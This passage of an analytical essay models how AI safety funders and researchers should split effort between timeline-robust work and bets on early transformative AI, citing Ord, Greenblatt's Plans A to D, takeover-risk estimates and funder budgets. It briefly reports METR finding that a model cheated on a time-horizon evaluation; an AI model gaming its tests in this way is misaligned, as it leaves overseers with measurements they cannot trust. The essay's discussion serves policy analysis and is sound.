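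### Why one person needn't hedge

When one person in a field of 1,100 changes jobs, the field's split between robust work and bets shifts by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Returns are nearly constant for that person, so their best choice depends on how the rest of the field is divided and on their own skills. The next table uses the original payoffs. "Budget wasted" is how much smaller the budget could be and still achieve as much if it were divided well.

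| Robust share of the field | Value of one more unit of robust work, relative to the bet | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 4% |
| 68% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 7% |
| 100% | 0.42 | 16% |

At the best split, one more unit of effort does as much good in robust work as in bets, so people should do whichever they are better at. If the field is split evenly, someone should choose a bet only if they would be more than 1.7 times as effective at it as at robust work.

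People who hedge individually, by splitting their own time between robust work and bets, usually waste talent. Suppose that in a year a security engineer can do two units of robust work or one unit of work on a bet, while a researcher with good access to an AI company can do one unit of robust work or two on the bet. Together they produce 1.5 units of each if both split their time equally, but two units of each, a third more, if both specialise.

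Ord agrees in the interview with Wiblin. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible timeline, but he doesn't think everyone has to prepare for all of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours interviewed in Qureshi (2026), likewise thinks not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage.

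### When everyone makes the same bet

Specialisation works only if people don't all specialise in the same thing. If everyone in the field makes the single-unit comparison, they will all find that 3.2 is more than 3 and choose the bet. Each person's reasoning is correct for one unit, but together they leave three scenarios with nothing. The same can happen when everyone reads the same news in the same week, such as METR's report on Anthropic.

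In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early transformative AI by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. He thinks the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival. He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but he knows of nobody who can see the whole portfolio of work.

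Whether the field has gone too far also depends on the forecast. With Ord's 5%, the bet gets nothing in the model, and with 33% it gets just over half the budget. A field that settled on the 68:32 split would waste about 18% of its budget with Ord's probabilities and about 5% with the 33% forecast. Ord's preferred long projects, such as founding a research field, aren't all robust in the sense used here. Many are specialist work for long timelines, which deserves a share of the budget mainly if robust projects are scarce or too general to do the same job.

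Telling people that the field neglects something may not correct the imbalance. If everyone who hears that robust work is short of staff moves into it, bets will be short of staff a year later. Someone who can see the whole field can do better by filling gaps a few at a time, and large funders are best placed to do this.

### Political will as another uncertainty

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, proposed Plans A to D, which match safety work to different levels of political will to avoid an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes Plan D as the plan for roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to get safety measures adopted. Plan A is for a world with a strong international agreement that countries enforce, and a slowdown in AI development. Greenblatt tentatively put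 the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since revised these figures and now expects Plan A to reduce the risk by less.

Cheap safeguards that ten insiders could install are a bet on Plan D, and tools for checking whether countries keep an agreement are a bet on Plan A. Both can fail for reasons unrelated to timelines or alignment difficulty. A safeguard that triples a company's costs might work perfectly and still go unused under Plan D.

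Political will also differs from alignment difficulty in that people can change it. On the original figures, raising the chance of a Plan A world by 1 percentage point, at the expense of Plan D, would cut takeover risk by 0.38 points. In a world certain to follow Plan D, research would do as much good by cutting the risk from 45% to about 44.6%. The think tank's head objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, and complains that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

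The author has a declared interest in more money for advocacy. The 38-point gap may also exaggerate what a campaign can achieve, because a world that signs such an agreement would probably differ from today's in other ways, perhaps because it had been through a frightening accident. Advocacy and research also make each other more valuable, since Plan A helps partly by giving researchers time, and good research is worth more if somebody will apply it. The allocation model leaves this out because it adds up the scenarios separately and doesn't let work in one area change the odds of another.

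The AI Futures Project, with Greenblatt among the contributors, published a detailed scenario called Plan A in July 2026. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a wise American president proposes joint regulation to China, and the agreement has to hold up even if each side expects the other to cheat. The scenario depends on reaching that agreement by 2029. On the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI may well exist more than a year earlier, so work on verification would have to start well before anyone knew whether governments wanted it.

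### How funders divide their money now

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, combines robust work and bets. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team, launched in 2025, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long, which makes that work closer to robust work than to a bet that transformative AI will arrive in 2027.

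Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and building up the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If doubling the money halves what the last dollar achieves, the last dollar in 2026 would do about a sixth as much good as in 2024. Returns may be falling more slowly than that, because Coefficient Giving says it is finding many more opportunities it is excited about and that staff time is its main constraint. But it is not a fully impartial judge of whether the new grants are as good as the old ones, because it is roughly tripling its own giving.

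Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected donations for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, although that total counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for just over half, so it has to consider how its own choices change the field's balance between robust work and bets.

The 13 listed funders are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Moskovitz and Tallinn are also backing a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. A LessWrong version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a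 long time. If a few donors share a mistaken forecast, much of the field's money will be spent based on it. Lightcone Commons reduces this risk somewhat because 15 people with rather different views recommend its grants.

A planned split is poor evidence of where the money goes, because the actual grants can differ from it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its round into three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, and expected the Freedom track to receive $2 million to $4 million. It received $31 million, about half the total and more than twice as much as the Main track. The fund may have had good reasons for the difference.

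Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of safety funding by scenario, and the nearest figures classify grants by subject. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), relying on someone else's analysis, reports that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. If that is right, one kind of supposedly robust work received most of that money, though the allocation may have changed a great deal since.

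A rough breakdown by scenario would be feasible. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money divides between causes by setting a lower and an upper limit for each. The lower limit includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on that cause, the upper limit includes every organisation with a substantial interest in it, and the best guess is the midpoint. The same method could work for the four test scenarios. The gap between the limits would also help identify robust work, because an organisation that could plausibly belong to all four scenarios is a candidate for it.

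### When to change the split

RAND recommends agreeing in advance on developments that would make planners reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for the automation of more than half of AI research and for AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. They don't want these developments to trigger a response automatically, partly because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They see the indicators as a way to organise regular reassessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

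METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a reason for caution about automatic funding rules. If the model's cheating counts as success, its time horizon is more than six working weeks, and RAND's software example may already have happened. If the cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is less than two working days. Under an automatic rule, METR's scoring of the cheating would have determined whether a funder moved hundreds of millions of dollars.

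A sensible trigger would therefore have the funder start a review by a fixed date and check which number in the model has changed. In the worked example, suppose news about automated research leads the funder to move half the probability of the long scenarios to the short ones, divided equally between easy and hard alignment. The bet's best share rises from 32% to 55%. Suppose instead that alignment methods keep working on much more capable models, in tests the models can't recognise as tests, and the funder therefore moves half the probability of the short, hard scenario to the short, easy one. The bet's best share falls to 9%.

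Even if the forecast stays the same, a funder should move money away from a bet if its team loses access to the company it hoped to influence, or if another donor has already paid for the best projects. It should move money towards bets if security and evaluation groups can't hire fast enough to spend the money they already have. Very short timelines can also count against a bet, since a safeguard that needs a year of work won't be ready if transformative AI is four months away.

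Small updates to a forecast rarely justify moving people. Suppose the probability of the short, hard scenario rises from 20% to 33%, so that the best share for robust work drops from 68% to 48%. A field that kept the old split would waste about 5% of its budget each year. Moving a fifth of the staff would also use up 5% of a year's effort if each person lost three months' work. The field would therefore need about a year to make up for the move, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026 alone. New money can change the split without moving anyone. A funder that spent 90% of $350 million on robust work last year and has $1 billion this year could lower that share to 68% and still more than double its funding for robust projects.
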